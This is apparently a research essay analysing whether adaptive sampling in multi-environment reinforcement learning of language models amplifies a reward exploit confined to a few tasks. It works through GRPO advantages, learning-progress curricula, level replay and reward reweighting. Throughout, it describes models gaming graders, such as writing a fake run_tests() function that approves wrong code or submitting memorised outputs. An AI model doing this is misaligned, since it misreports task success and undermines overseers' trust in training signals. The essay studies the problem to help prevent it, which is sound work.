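# How adaptive sampling in reinforcement learning can amplify a reward exploit confined to a few tasks

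## Training on many environments, and the argument to be tested

In the reinforcement learning (RL) stage of language-model training, the model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage usually comes after the model has learned to predict text and imitate worked examples. Recent RL runs mix many kinds of task, and many runs choose the next task based on the model's recent scores. If the scoring of one kind of task has a flaw and the model learns to exploit it, this selection rule may send the model back to that task more often.

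An environment is a family of tasks that share one grader, such as a few thousand coding problems with hidden tests. A task, or prompt, is one problem inside an environment, and a rollout is one complete attempt at it, which can be a page of algebra or several hours of work in a terminal. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 147 environments, from software and finance to games, with a total of 2,201,439 tasks. The first 200 training steps covered 30,509 of them, about 1.4%. Small runs can also have too few rollouts to cover every task in each update. *GlyphBench* (2026) describes one model trained on 100 game tasks with 1,024 rollouts per update in groups of 32, so each update had only 32 groups for the 100 tasks.

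The reason to mix environments is breadth. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares 20,000 problems from a single environment with 20,000 problems spread over four, and the spread improved results on mathematics benchmarks that lay outside the training domain. The price is that somebody has to decide how much of each environment the model gets. *MIMESIS* (2026), which covers the training of models that imitate human users, writes this decision into the training objective. In simplified notation:

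J = Σ p(d) · R(d)

The sum runs over the environments d, R(d) is the model's expected reward in environment d, and p(d) is the sampling weight, the probability that the next task comes from d. With fixed weights, the objective stays the same for the whole run. An adaptive sampler changes p(d) according to recent results, so the objective changes during the run.

### How a group of rollouts becomes an update

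Most of the runs discussed here use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close relative. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method as a cheaper alternative to an older algorithm, PPO, which needs a second network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO gets its estimate from the model's other attempts at the same prompt. The model makes K rollouts for one prompt (a group), the grader gives each a reward, and each rollout receives an advantage:

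advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in the rollout then has that advantage. The optimiser makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely, within limits that keep each update small.

In a group of eight rollouts where two pass the tests and earn 1 and six fail and earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one gets −0.58. If all eight had passed or all eight had failed, every reward would equal the mean, and this zero-variance group would contribute no update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that when rewards are 0 or 1, the update from a group of K rollouts with k successes equals the difference between the average gradient directions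 of its passing and failing rollouts, multiplied by √(k(K − k))/K. For K = 8, that multiplier is 0.33 at one success, 0.43 at two and 0.5 at four.

GRPO compares rollouts only within a group, so high scores in an environment do not make its advantages larger. Giving 100 points for success does not make them larger either, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. An environment's share of the training depends mostly on how many mixed groups the run draws from it. Under equal sampling, a flaw in one of 147 environments can therefore affect about 0.7% of the groups, and it can affect more only if the environment's sampling weight changes.

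### Exploits, and where they work

The measured reward is what the grader assigns. The true reward is what the grader would assign if it measured the intended goal. An exploit, or reward hack, is behaviour that earns measured reward without doing the intended task.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) builds a clean example from 992 LeetCode problems. The model is told in the prompt that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate its solution, but it isn't shown the function. It can therefore write its own `run_tests()`, which one part of the grader will run. The measured reward is 0.5 if the code compiles, plus 3 if it passes either the hidden tests or this weaker check. A wrong solution with a test function that approves anything receives 3.5, the same as a correct solution. Without the weaker check, the same rollout would receive 0.5, which is its true reward.

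Now suppose that one of the two passing rollouts in the group of eight was an exploit of this kind. (GRPO's advantages do not change when all rewards shift or scale together, so 1 and 0 can stand for 3.5 and 0.5 as long as all the code compiles.)

| Rollout | Measured reward | Advantage from measured reward | True reward | Advantage from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +2.65 |
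| Exploit | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Each of six failures | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.38 |

The update strengthens the exploit as much as the honest solution, whereas an update based on a sound grader would have weakened the exploit. The effect is larger on a prompt too hard for any honest success. The true rewards are then all 0 and would have given no learning signal, but the measured rewards give a lone exploit an advantage of +2.65.

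Deng and colleagues count a rollout as a hack if its test function is rigged, even when its solution is also correct. Their hacking rate therefore measures how often the model rigs the test function, which can be higher than how often it receives unearned reward.

A confined exploit earns reward in only one or a few of a run's environments. For example, writing a fake `run_tests()` can fool some graders but earns nothing from one that compares a final number with a stored answer. Because all environments train the same weights, the model may well also use the exploit in environments where it earns nothing.

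### Why runs choose their tasks adaptively

Equal sampling is a workable default. The run in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) gave its four environments equal shares of episodes, and the model's success rate rose in all four. But equal sampling wastes rollouts on groups with zero reward variance, which give no training signal. If the model succeeds on a prompt with probability p, a group of K rollouts has zero variance with probability p^K + (1 − p)^K, which is close to 1 for tasks the model almost always or almost never solves. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the success rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and found that 44% of groups would have zero variance at K = 8 and 32% at K = 16. In their small simulated run, the share rose towards 100% during training because more prompts became easy. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion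 via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that the share peaked at 85% during training.

Training is most efficient on prompts of medium difficulty. *DRIFT* (2026) places the reliable band between success rates of 0.2 and 0.8, where at least 83.2% of groups contain both a success and a failure. A group that provides no learning signal wastes little compute when each rollout is one short answer. It could waste far more in the training run by Zarov and colleagues, who made 16 rollouts per group and let each run for up to two hours at the start of training and just over five by the end.

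Three families of methods try to avoid this, each at a different level. Learning-progress curricula act on whole environments, raising the sampling weight of an environment whose average reward is changing and lowering it where the reward has gone flat. Level replay acts on individual tasks. It scores each task by the size of its advantages on recent visits and returns more often to tasks with high scores. Prompt filters act on groups. The best-known filter, the dynamic sampling in DAPO, discards zero-variance groups and draws more prompts until the batch is full. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this removes the useless groups only after the run has generated their rollouts. Its own method predicts each prompt's difficulty beforehand and keeps those of medium difficulty.

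The families overlap. *EP-GRPO* (2026) mentions MT-GRPO, which reweights tasks by how much they are improving and also corrects for differences in how often they produce zero-variance groups. A single run can also combine the families. Zarov and colleagues used a learning-progress rule to pick the environment and level replay to pick the task inside it, then dropped the resulting zero-variance groups.

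All of these rules work from measured reward, and that is where the worry starts.

### Four premises and their objections

The claim that adaptive sampling amplifies a confined exploit breaks into four premises:

1. An exploit raises measured reward quickly in one environment.
2. The sampler receives only measured reward, so its weight on that environment rises.
3. The extra samples make the exploit take over sooner and more firmly.
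4. The averages that engineers watch do not reveal it.

The argument fails differently depending on which premise is false. If the sampling weight does not rise, the exploit may still come to dominate its environment, but the sampler is not the cause. If the weight rises but the extra samples do not strengthen the exploit, the run suffers little harm beyond wasted compute. If the averages reveal the exploit, the amplification is still real, but somebody can stop the run and fix the grader.

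The first premise is that exploits raise measured reward quickly. That they raise it is almost true by definition, but the speed needs evidence. Deng and colleagues observed that a model which rarely hacks before RL can still find the exploit and amplify it rapidly. The gain can also be very large. One of Zarov and colleagues' agents, asked to write a compiler, submitted a table of memorised outputs that scored more than four times the best honest result. Real breakthroughs can produce the same jumps, however. A model that finally learns to put its answer where the grader can read it may go from near zero to a respectable score within a few steps, and the reward curve alone cannot distinguish that gain from one produced by a fake test function. This barely weakens the premise, which requires only that exploits cause jumps. It is a bigger problem for the obvious remedy of ignoring jumps, because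 adaptive sampling is designed to respond to them, and ignoring them all would remove its benefit along with the risk.

The premise about sampling weights could easily hold for one family of samplers and fail for another, because it depends on the formula. Some samplers damp sudden jumps in reward. The learning-progress rule in the run of Zarov and colleagues divides each change in reward by the environment's recent variability, caps the result, and averages it over a horizon of about 140 steps in a 200-step run. A sudden gain that levels off within ten steps may raise that average only modestly. A prompt filter checks only whether the rollouts in a group differ in reward, not how reward changes over time, so an exploit affects it differently. The premise is false by construction when every environment gets an equal share, as in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*.

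Even where the weight does rise, it may rise too late to matter, because the slow stage of an exploit's growth comes before any reward moves. GRPO can reinforce only what the model has already tried. If 1 rollout in 1,000 in some environment uses the exploit, a group of 16 contains at least one such rollout 1.6% of the time, and the remaining groups cannot reinforce it. At a rate of 1 in 20, the figure is 56%. While the exploit is rare, it adds almost nothing to the environment's average reward, so a learning-progress sampler does not respond by sending more samples. By the time it does, the exploit may be only a few steps from taking over under any sampling rule. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts exploit the grader, and they found that more rollouts per prompt can bring the onset forward. But their runs trained on a single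 environment and fixed the number of rollouts in advance, whereas the argument concerns extra samples that arrive in response to the exploit. An early onset would also not establish the separate claim that the exploit is learned "more firmly", meaning that it is harder to remove afterwards.

Simple dilution supports the premise about averages. If an exploit lifts the mean reward in one environment from 0.2 to 0.9, the equally weighted average over 147 environments rises by 0.7/147, or about 0.005. Few people would stop a run over a change that small, especially an increase. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed RL runs, describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. This supports the general point that a model can get worse while its reward curve looks healthy. It is weaker support for the premise, because nothing in the episode depended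 on an adaptive sampler or on a flaw confined to one environment among many. Engineers can also look at more than the average. *GlyphBench*, for example, plots a separate training curve for each of its 100 tasks.

The more awkward objection is that the argument's claims about sampling weight and about averages are in tension. A mean over all rollouts weights each environment by how often it is sampled. If the sampler sends a tenth of the rollouts to the exploited environment, the inflated scores carry a tenth of the weight in the average instead of 1/147. The more the sampler favors that environment, the harder the exploit is to miss on a chart of this mean. Whether both claims can hold depends on which average the engineers plot and how much scores in the other environments are changing at the same time.

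## Learning-progress curricula: how a sudden reward gain raises an environment's sampling weight

Learning progress is the improvement in a model's performance on a task over a stretch of training. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, write it as a difference:

LP(m) = P(m, after n more rounds) − P(m, now)

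P(m) is performance on task m, and a round is the training between one choice of task and the next. A sampler that knew how much P(m) would change over the next round for every environment could pick the one where more training would help most. Samplers can't observe this future change, so they estimate it from the recent change in reward. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that this estimate is noisy and can be out of date, because it describes an earlier version of the model. They also show that picking the task with the most expected progress is optimal under three conditions: all tasks matter equally, training on one does not immediately change performance on the others, and training now does not change what the model can learn later.

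None of these conditions covers a faulty grader, because the analysis takes P as given. The estimate of progress can be accurate even when the model is exploiting the grader, because the measured reward is rising and more training on that environment would raise it further.

### From prediction loss to reward

*Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi, 2026) traces the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed in 1991 to reward an agent according to how much an observation reduces prediction loss.

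Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, used learning progress to choose training tasks. They treated the choice as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of a gambler who must find out which slot machine pays best while playing. The bandit's reward was a measure of learning progress, in the simplest version how much training on a batch reduced the network's loss on that batch. On 169 copying tasks of varying length, the network solved the hardest one about twice as fast with the best measure as with uniform sampling.

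That design limited the effect of a sudden jump in two ways. It treated every gain above the 80th percentile of past gains as if it were at the 80th percentile, and it made 5% of its choices uniformly at random across the tasks. Graves and colleagues also proved that their simplest signal equals true progress plus the variance of the gradient, so when two tasks show equal progress, it favours the one with noisier gradients.

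"Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks" reports that uniform sampling was surprisingly hard to beat. Its possible explanation is that the tasks on which a network improves fastest probably dominate the gradients anyway, which creates an implicit curriculum. Something similar should happen to an exploit under GRPO. As an environment moves from groups in which every attempt fails to groups with mixed results, its share of the update grows even if its share of the samples does not, and a sampler that favors learning progress adds to that growth.

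Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, brought the method to reinforcement learning and measured progress by the slope of the score curve. In their idealised picture, the sampler starts with equal weights, moves towards the first task whose score rises, and moves on once that score flattens and the next one starts to climb. Their simplest algorithm keeps a moving average Q of the changes in each task's score:

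Q = 0.1 × latest change + 0.9 × previous Q

It then samples each task with probability proportional to e^(|Q|/τ), where the temperature τ sets how strongly the sampler favours tasks with a large |Q|. Taking the absolute value also gives more weight to tasks on which performance is falling, since a fall suggests that the model is forgetting a skill and needs more practice. In the paper's experiments on adding decimal numbers, the absolute value improved almost every version of the algorithm.

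The same work contains an early case of a confined exploit under a learning-progress curriculum. One experiment trained an agent on five Minecraft mazes of increasing difficulty, the first of which was a single room with a target worth 1,000 points. The agent could earn almost the full reward there by circling backwards around the room, but this habit was of little use for finding doorways or crossing lava. Matiisen and colleagues added a penalty for moving backwards, which fixed most runs, and discarded some of the others. They do not report how the exploit affected the sampling weights, so the case shows that a confined exploit can arise under such a curriculum, but not whether the curriculum amplifies it.

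### The rule in a 147-environment run

Zarov and colleagues built their environment sampler on this algorithm. After each training step, the sampler takes the environment's mean reward r and compares it with the previous one:

change = (r now − r before) / σ, clipped to between −6 and +6

Here σ is the exponentially weighted standard deviation of the environment's recent rewards, with a floor of 0.001. The weighting factor of 0.734 gives it a memory of about four steps. The clip puts a fixed limit on the effect of any one extreme step.

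The changes then go into a much slower moving average:

g = 0.993 × previous g + 0.007 × change

The environment's score is |g|, and its sampling weight is proportional to e^(|g|/0.1). A score of 0 gives a relative weight of 1, a score of 0.1 gives 2.7, and a score of 0.2 gives 7.4. The sampler divides each weight by the sum of all the weights to get the sampling probability. Environments that the run has not yet sampled go first.

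Zarov and colleagues fitted the two averaging factors to trial runs, choosing the values that best predicted the next reward. This is a sensible way to track progress, but it shows little about how the rule treats an exploit, whose rewards may be as predictable as legitimate ones.

### What a sudden gain does to the weight

The figures in this part are calculated from the published formula, not observed in the run. They assume rewards between 0 and 1, one reward reading per environment per step, and the usual recursive formula for an exponentially weighted variance. They also assume that the other 146 environments score 0, which is the most favourable case for the argument.

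One step can raise an environment's score by at most 0.042, because the clip limits the change to 6 and the moving average multiplies it by 0.007. An increase of 0.042 multiplies the environment's weight by e^0.42, or about 1.5, and raises its share of samples from 0.68% to 1.03%. If the reward has been constant, σ is at its floor, so any rise of 0.006 or more reaches the clip and has this maximum effect.

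A longer climb adds more, but later steps count for less because the climb itself raises σ. Suppose an exploit takes an environment's reward from 0 to 1 in 20 equal steps of 0.05. The first step counts as a normalised change of 6, because the reward had barely varied before it. The second counts as only 2.3, the third as 1.2 and the tenth as less than 0.4. On a straight climb, σ settles at about 3.2 times the step size, so the normalised change settles at about 0.31. After 20 steps the score is 0.103, and the environment's share has risen roughly threefold, to 1.9%.

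| Reward history of one environment | Score | Relative weight | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 1.0 | 0.7% |
| One jump from 0 to 1, just completed | 0.042 | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Climb from 0 to 1 in 10 steps | 0.087 | 2.4 | 1.6% |
| Climb from 0 to 1 in 20 steps | 0.103 | 2.8 | 1.9% |
| Climb from 0 to 1 in 100 steps | 0.193 | 6.9 | 4.5% |
| 20-step climb, then 100 flat steps | 0.051 | 1.7 | 1.1% |

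Most of the damping comes from dividing by σ. If σ had stayed at a quiet-period value of 0.01 throughout the 20-step climb, each step would have counted as 5, the score would have reached 0.66, and the environment would have taken 83% of all samples. This doesn't happen because σ depends mainly on recent steps, so within four steps it includes the climb in the environment's normal variability.

All the climbs in the table end at the same reward, but the slowest gets the most weight. Once a climb is under way, each step counts as about 0.31 however much the reward rises, so the score depends mainly on how long the reward keeps rising. An environment where the model learns a hard skill legitimately over 100 steps gets more than twice the share of one where an exploit takes over in 20.

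Under this rule, the feedback loop between sampling and the exploit limits itself, at least as far as the environment sampler goes. If the extra samples speed up the exploit, the reward climb gets shorter, which gives the environment less weight. Halving the climb from 20 steps to 10 lowers the environment's final share from 1.9% to 1.6%.

Even a threefold share gives the exploited environment many more attempts. The run began with 200 groups per step, or about 1.4 per environment under equal sampling. Assuming the climb stays the same, the exploited environment would receive about 61 groups over those 20 steps instead of 27. With 16 rollouts per group, that is more than 500 extra attempts.

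This estimate is generous, though, because the weights depend only on relative progress, and in a working run many other rewards are also rising. If every other environment scored 0.05, the exploited one's share would end at about 1.2%. If every other environment matched its score of 0.103, its share would stay at 0.7%.

### Plain learning progress has no such brake

In the algorithm of Matiisen and colleagues, a task's score is proportional to its gain in reward, because the algorithm neither divides by σ nor clips the score. The faster the policy learns an exploit, the higher the task's score and the more often the task is sampled, which speeds up learning of the exploit further.

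The size of this increase in sampling weight depends on the temperature. Matiisen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.0004 in their addition experiments. With the same constants and 147 environments, a single rise of 0.01 in one environment's reward would multiply its weight by 12 and give it 7.7% of the samples. A rise of 0.05 would give it more than 99.9%.

This stress test of the formula is somewhat unfair, because Matiisen and colleagues chose that temperature for accuracy scores measured on thousands of validation examples, where a change of 0.01 is meaningful. Someone training a language model on a handful of rollouts per environment would need a much higher temperature to keep noise from dominating the curriculum. By contrast, with the constants of Zarov and colleagues and no division by σ, the whole climb from 0 to 1 would multiply the weight by only 1.07. Two rules that are both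 described as "learning-progress sampling" can therefore differ by a factor of thousands in how strongly they respond to the same exploit, so the second premise can't be judged for learning-progress sampling as a whole.

In the older algorithm, the average shrinks by a tenth at each visit where the reward doesn't change, so the environment's weight falls quickly once the reward levels off. At the peak of a 20-step climb, the environment gets nearly all the samples, but within about 50 visits without a change, its weight is down to twice the normal level. Under the newer rule, the weight peaks much lower and, by coincidence, is also about twice the normal level after 50 steps without a change.

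### Rare successes and noisy rewards

While an exploit is still rare, it hardly moves the average reward, so a sampler that uses plain learning progress at a moderate temperature cannot respond to it. This objection to the argument does not fully hold for a rule that divides by σ.

When an environment is so hard that every rollout has failed for many steps, its σ is at the floor. If one rollout in a group of 16 then finds an exploit, the mean reward rises from 0 to 0.06, the normalised change reaches the clip, and the weight rises by half. Even one success among 160 rollouts would have the same effect. If the reward falls back to 0 at the next reading, the normalised change is only −2.3 because σ has risen, and the environment keeps a relative weight of about 1.3.

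The rule can therefore respond to the first sighting of an exploit in environments where no honest solution competes with it. It responds the same way to an honest first success, which is very useful. The effect is also small in absolute terms, so if the exploit occurs once in a thousand attempts, 50% more samples may not produce another sighting. Environments with a perfectly steady mean reward may also be rare. Zarov and colleagues penalise malformed and failed tool calls, and if those penalties enter the mean reward, σ will usually sit above its floor.

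Most environments are noisy simply because they get only one or two groups per step, so their mean reward depends heavily on which tasks the sampler draws. The mean can move by several tenths when the sampler draws an easy task at one step and a hard one at the next. With 200 groups per step split across all environments at equal weights, an environment would also get no group in about a quarter of steps.

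Noise raises σ, which shrinks the effect of a real climb on the score. If random variation in the readings has a standard deviation of 0.2, the 20-step climb multiplies the weight by only about 1.3 instead of 2.8. Noise also causes random changes in the readings, but a random rise usually reverses at the next reading. If σ were constant, these changes would nearly cancel in the slow average and leave the weight within about 10% of normal. Because σ fluctuates, the cancellation is imperfect, and some environments will gain weight by luck.

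Other progress signals handle noise worse. An agent that seeks large prediction errors will keep returning to anything unpredictable, such as a television showing static, long after it has learned all it can there. Blad and colleagues tested this with an image classifier that chose among groups of images in which 0% to 75% of the labels were irreducible noise. Prediction error drew the sampler to the noisiest group. Their alternative, which measures how far each sample pushes the network's parameters in the direction they are already moving, spread the samples almost evenly across the groups.

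I doubt that such a signal would also filter out exploits. An exploit is a consistent pattern that the network can learn, so it should move the parameters as steadily as a skill does.

Blad and colleagues note that steady parameter change does not guarantee better performance on the task, because some of what a model learns may never be useful.

### A real breakthrough with the same curve

The formula uses only the mean reward, so a real breakthrough gets the same weight as an exploit with the same reward curve. Changing the temperature, the clip or the averaging factors cannot separate the two cases. A lower clip, for example, slows the response to both.

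Slowing it may do little harm, however. Blad and colleagues observe that training often goes through a plateau followed by an abrupt improvement, and that a signal based on changes in loss shows no progress during the plateau. The same is true of changes in reward. A learning-progress sampler therefore gives a skill few extra samples before its breakthrough, when they would help most, and adds more once the model has begun to succeed. Those later samples can only help the model get from its first successes to mastery.

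### The weight outlasts the climb

After the reward levels off, the changes are 0 and the score shrinks by 0.7% per step, halving in about 99 steps. If an exploit saturates at step 60 of a 200-step run, its environment would still have about 1.5 times the normal sampling weight at the end.

Zarov and colleagues report that the sampler drew less from environments as their performance saturated. This fits the formula, but the decline it predicts is slow. At 200 groups per step, the exploited environment would receive about 290 groups in the 100 steps after its reward climbed, compared with 136 under equal sampling.

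Whether these late samples do harm depends on how consistently the model uses the exploit. If every rollout uses it and earns the same reward, the groups have zero variance and only use up compute. If one rollout in ten still attempts an honest solution and fails, most groups of 16 are mixed, and each mixed group pushes the model further towards the exploit. The slow average supplies more of these mixed groups while honest attempts are becoming rare.

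### Repairing the grader

Engineers who find an exploit usually fix the grader, and the measured reward then drops sharply. A curriculum that measures progress as the absolute change in reward would probably count this drop as progress and sample the environment more often again.

With the algorithm of Matiisen and colleagues, a crash in reward from 1 to 0 would raise the environment's sampling weight. The earlier climb stops having much effect on the average, Q, within a few dozen visits, so the crash leaves Q at about −0.1. The algorithm uses the absolute value of Q, which gives the environment a very high score.

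The slower rule behaves differently because it takes the absolute value after averaging. Suppose the repair comes 30 steps after the exploit saturates. By then the score has decayed from 0.103 to 0.084. The crash counts as −6 and subtracts 0.042, which leaves 0.041. The relative weight falls from 2.3 to 1.5, so the environment is sampled less often after the repair. A one-step crash would raise the weight only if the score were already below about 0.021. After a 20-step climb, the score needs more than 220 flat steps to decay that far, which is longer than the whole run.

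The expected effect does appear if the exploit was already earning the full reward when the run first sampled the environment. In that case the score is 0, the crash takes g to −0.042, and the weight rises by half. As the model then relearns the task honestly, the positive changes first cancel the negative average, so the weight falls back towards normal just as the model begins to improve.

Extra samples after a grader is repaired can help, because the model needs practice under a sound grader to replace an exploit that no longer earns reward. But if the repair is only partial, the extra samples give the model more chances to find any remaining flaw.

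A signed rule gives less weight to falling rewards than to flat ones. In *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Li and Hutter (2026) compared signed and absolute versions of a rule on a simulated four-legged robot. Both used the difference between two consecutive average rewards, and they differed only in that the absolute version ignored its sign. In the first test, the robot had to walk at speeds from eight ranges between 0 and 4 metres per second. The signed version shifted training from slow speeds to fast ones and tracked them best overall. The absolute version at first gave too little weight to the easy speeds because rewards on the hard ones fluctuated so much, and later gave too much weight to small oscillations on the easy ones.

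That result conflicts with the 2017 result, in which the absolute value helped. Averaging may explain the difference. Matiisen and colleagues averaged the changes before taking the absolute value, so opposite fluctuations could cancel, while the absolute rule that Li and colleagues tested counts each change in full. Signed and absolute rules treat a growing exploit the same way, because the change in reward is positive. After the repair, when reward falls, a signed rule gives fewer samples to an environment where the model has something to unlearn.

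### Shifting the reward instead of the samples

A sampler changes how often the model practises in an environment. Progress can also change what the model earns for each answer. Zhi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, trained chat models on eight separate scores, such as correctness, fluency and instruction-following, all given by a language model acting as judge. The total reward is a weighted sum of the eight, and the weights move towards the scores that are improving:

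new weight ∝ old weight × e^(3Q)

Q is the latest change in (mean − 0.1 × standard deviation), where both are moving averages of that score. Subtracting the standard deviation term penalises gains that come with more variability. Q can be negative, so an environment loses sampling weight when its score falls.

Each update multiplies the previous weight, so if the weights update at every step, the changes in score add up in the exponent and the weight depends on the total gain since the start. If one score rose from 0.2 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 while the other seven stayed flat, its weight would go from 12.5% of the reward to about 54% (ignoring the small penalty for variability). The weight would stay there after the score levelled off, until other scores began to rise. If repairing the judge brought the score back to 0.2, the weight would return to its starting value.

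This amplifies an exploit more directly than extra sampling does. Suppose a model finds a style of answer that the judge overrates for fluency. An ordinary answer scores 0.2 for fluency and 0.8 on each of the other seven measures, while an answer in the exploiting style scores 0.9 for fluency and 0.7 on each of the others. With equal weights, both total 0.725, so GRPO reinforces neither over the other. If the average fluency score then rises from 0.2 to 0.4 as the style spreads, fluency's weight goes from 12.5% to about 21%. The totals become 0.68 for the ordinary answer and 0.74 for the exploit, so GRPO now reinforces the exploit over the ordinary answer without any extra sampling.

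Zhi and colleagues also adjust the weight of each category of training data in the loss. A category gains weight when its answers differ widely on the scores that currently matter most. An exploit that appears in about half of the answers would create this spread, so the two mechanisms could reinforce each other.

Their results show no sign of this. Compared with fixed equal weights, the method raised the average over seven benchmarks from 48.5 to 50.0 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 62.2 to 63.7 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Scores also rose on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with fixed answers, where a style that pleases a judge should not help. But benchmark averages are poorly suited to detecting an exploit in one of eight scores, and training reward rose most in creative writing and chat, where a judge's opinion is hardest to check.

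## Prioritized level replay and scores that favour half-solved tasks

A learning-progress sampler needs several reward measurements to estimate a trend. That works for an environment, which a run visits at almost every step, but a single task may come up only once or twice in the run. Level replay can score a task after one visit, because it uses the gap between the model's actual and expected reward on that visit.

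Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, developed the method for video games in which a program generates each level from a random seed. A level is to such a game what a task is to an environment. They trained their agents with PPO, in which a second network, the critic, predicts the reward still to come. The critic's error at step t is

δ(t) = r(t) + γ · V(t+1) − V(t)

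Here r(t) is the reward received, V(t) is the critic's prediction and γ is a discount factor. Adding up the errors from step t onwards, with later ones counting for less, gives an estimate of the advantage at that step:

advantage(t) = Σ (γλ)^(k−t) · δ(k), summed over k from t to the end of the episode

The constant λ sets how quickly the later errors lose weight. The level's score is the average absolute advantage over the latest episode. The score is low on levels the agent has mastered, and also on levels far beyond its ability, because the agent always fails there and the critic correctly predicts this. High scores come from levels in between, where the outcome still varies.

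The sampler ranks the levels it has already visited by score and draws level i with probability

P(i) = (1 − ρ) · w(i) / Σ w(j) + ρ · s(i) / Σ s(j), where w(i) = (1/rank(i))^(1/β)

The staleness s(i) is the number of episodes since the agent last played level i. Scores go out of date as the agent changes, so the staleness term makes the agent more likely to replay levels it hasn't played recently, which updates their scores. The temperature β sets how steeply the weights fall with rank. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel used β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1 for their main results. With these values, the top-ranked level has 1,024 times the weight of the next one and receives about 90% of all replay draws until its score changes.

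They tested the method on 16 games with 200 training levels each. On levels the agents had never seen, it raised the average return by 28% over uniform sampling. An image-augmentation method raised it by 30% alone and by 76% when combined with replay. The slope-based rule of Matiisen and colleagues gained 3% in the same comparison. Replay brought no gain without the staleness term.

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel also warned that a level's score should eventually fall as visits accumulate, or sampling may concentrate on a few levels. The scores in use today vary widely in how well they meet this condition, which explains much of their effect on an exploit.

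Under the original score, a rare exploit raises its task's priority only briefly. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 or 0 at the end, there is no discounting, and the critic predicts 0.02 throughout because the model nearly always fails. An ordinary failure then scores 0.02 and a successful exploit scores 0.98, which probably puts the task at or near the top of the ranking. But the score depends only on the latest episode, so the next failure returns it to about 0.02.

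### Regret and the highest return so far

Later versions replaced the absolute error with an estimate of regret, the best possible return on a level minus the return the current policy achieves. On an impossible level even the best policy fails, so the regret is 0 and does not raise the level's priority. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proved in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that a version of level replay based on true regret minimises the agent's worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium between agent and sampler.

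Nobody knows the best possible return on most levels, so samplers estimate regret in one of two ways. Positive value loss is the original score with the negative advantages set to 0:

positive value loss = average over t of max(advantage(t), 0)

Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, uses the highest return that any episode on the level has achieved so far in training, R_max:

MaxMC = average over t of (R_max − V(t))

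Jiang, Dennis and colleagues introduced MaxMC because positive value loss depends heavily on the current policy, which may be far from the best one. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, by Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), adds that positive value loss picks out moments when the agent does better than expected, even though it is meant to find levels where the agent does badly. *PACE* (2026) describes a trade-off between estimates that rely on a critic, which inherit its errors, and estimates that rely on raw returns, which are noisy.

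Both formulas simplify when a task gives a reward of 1 or 0 at the end and the critic correctly predicts the success rate p throughout the episode. Positive value loss then averages p(1 − p). MaxMC is 0 until the first success and 1 − p from then on.

Under MaxMC, one successful exploit can therefore move a task from the bottom of the ranking to the top. If the model uses the exploit in 1% of its rollouts and never solves the task honestly, the apparent regret is 0.99. It falls to 0.5 when half of the rollouts use the exploit, and to 0 only when all of them do. Unlike the original score, the MaxMC score stays high after repeated failures, because R_max never decreases.

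MaxMC gives its highest score while the exploit is still rare, which weakens the objection that extra samples arrive too late to matter. Extra attempts should strengthen an exploit that works on one task most at that stage.

A sampler that computed regret exactly would make the same choice as one using MaxMC here, because if the exploit earns a reward of 1, the best possible measured return is 1. The true regret on a task with no honest solution is 0, but the exploit can make the measured regret positive. Regret then no longer keeps the sampler away from impossible tasks, which was its appeal as a score.

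An explicit check for impossible levels would have the same problem. Mead and colleagues note that MaxMC needs at least one high-return rollout, which is unlikely on the hardest levels. Their own estimate is based instead on points in an episode where the agent's prospects got worse. Because it can give high scores to levels that have no solution, they set the score to 0 for any level the agent has never solved. If the grader accepted a single exploit on an impossible level, that level would count as solved and its score would no longer be set to 0.

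MaxMC could also cause trouble after engineers repair the grader, because the record return from the exploit stays in memory although no rollout can reach it any more. As the critic learns that the exploit now earns nothing, V falls towards 0 and the apparent regret rises towards 1. On a task with no honest solution, it would stay there for the rest of the run unless somebody cleared the record. Positive value loss drops to 0 at first, because rewards fall short of the critic's predictions and all the advantages are negative. The original absolute score jumps at the repair, because it counts negative advantages as much as positive ones, and then fades as the critic adjusts.

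### Learnability

Neither estimate tracked regret well in tests. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) took an agent trained with MaxMC on a simulated robot-navigation task and collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. MaxMC scores correlated slightly with the success rate and not at all with how much the agent could still learn from a level. Positive value loss did a little better, but it was so noisy that levels the agent had already solved ranked alongside the useful ones. The researchers suspected that the critic was poor because the robot saw too little of its surroundings for the critic to predict its chances of success.

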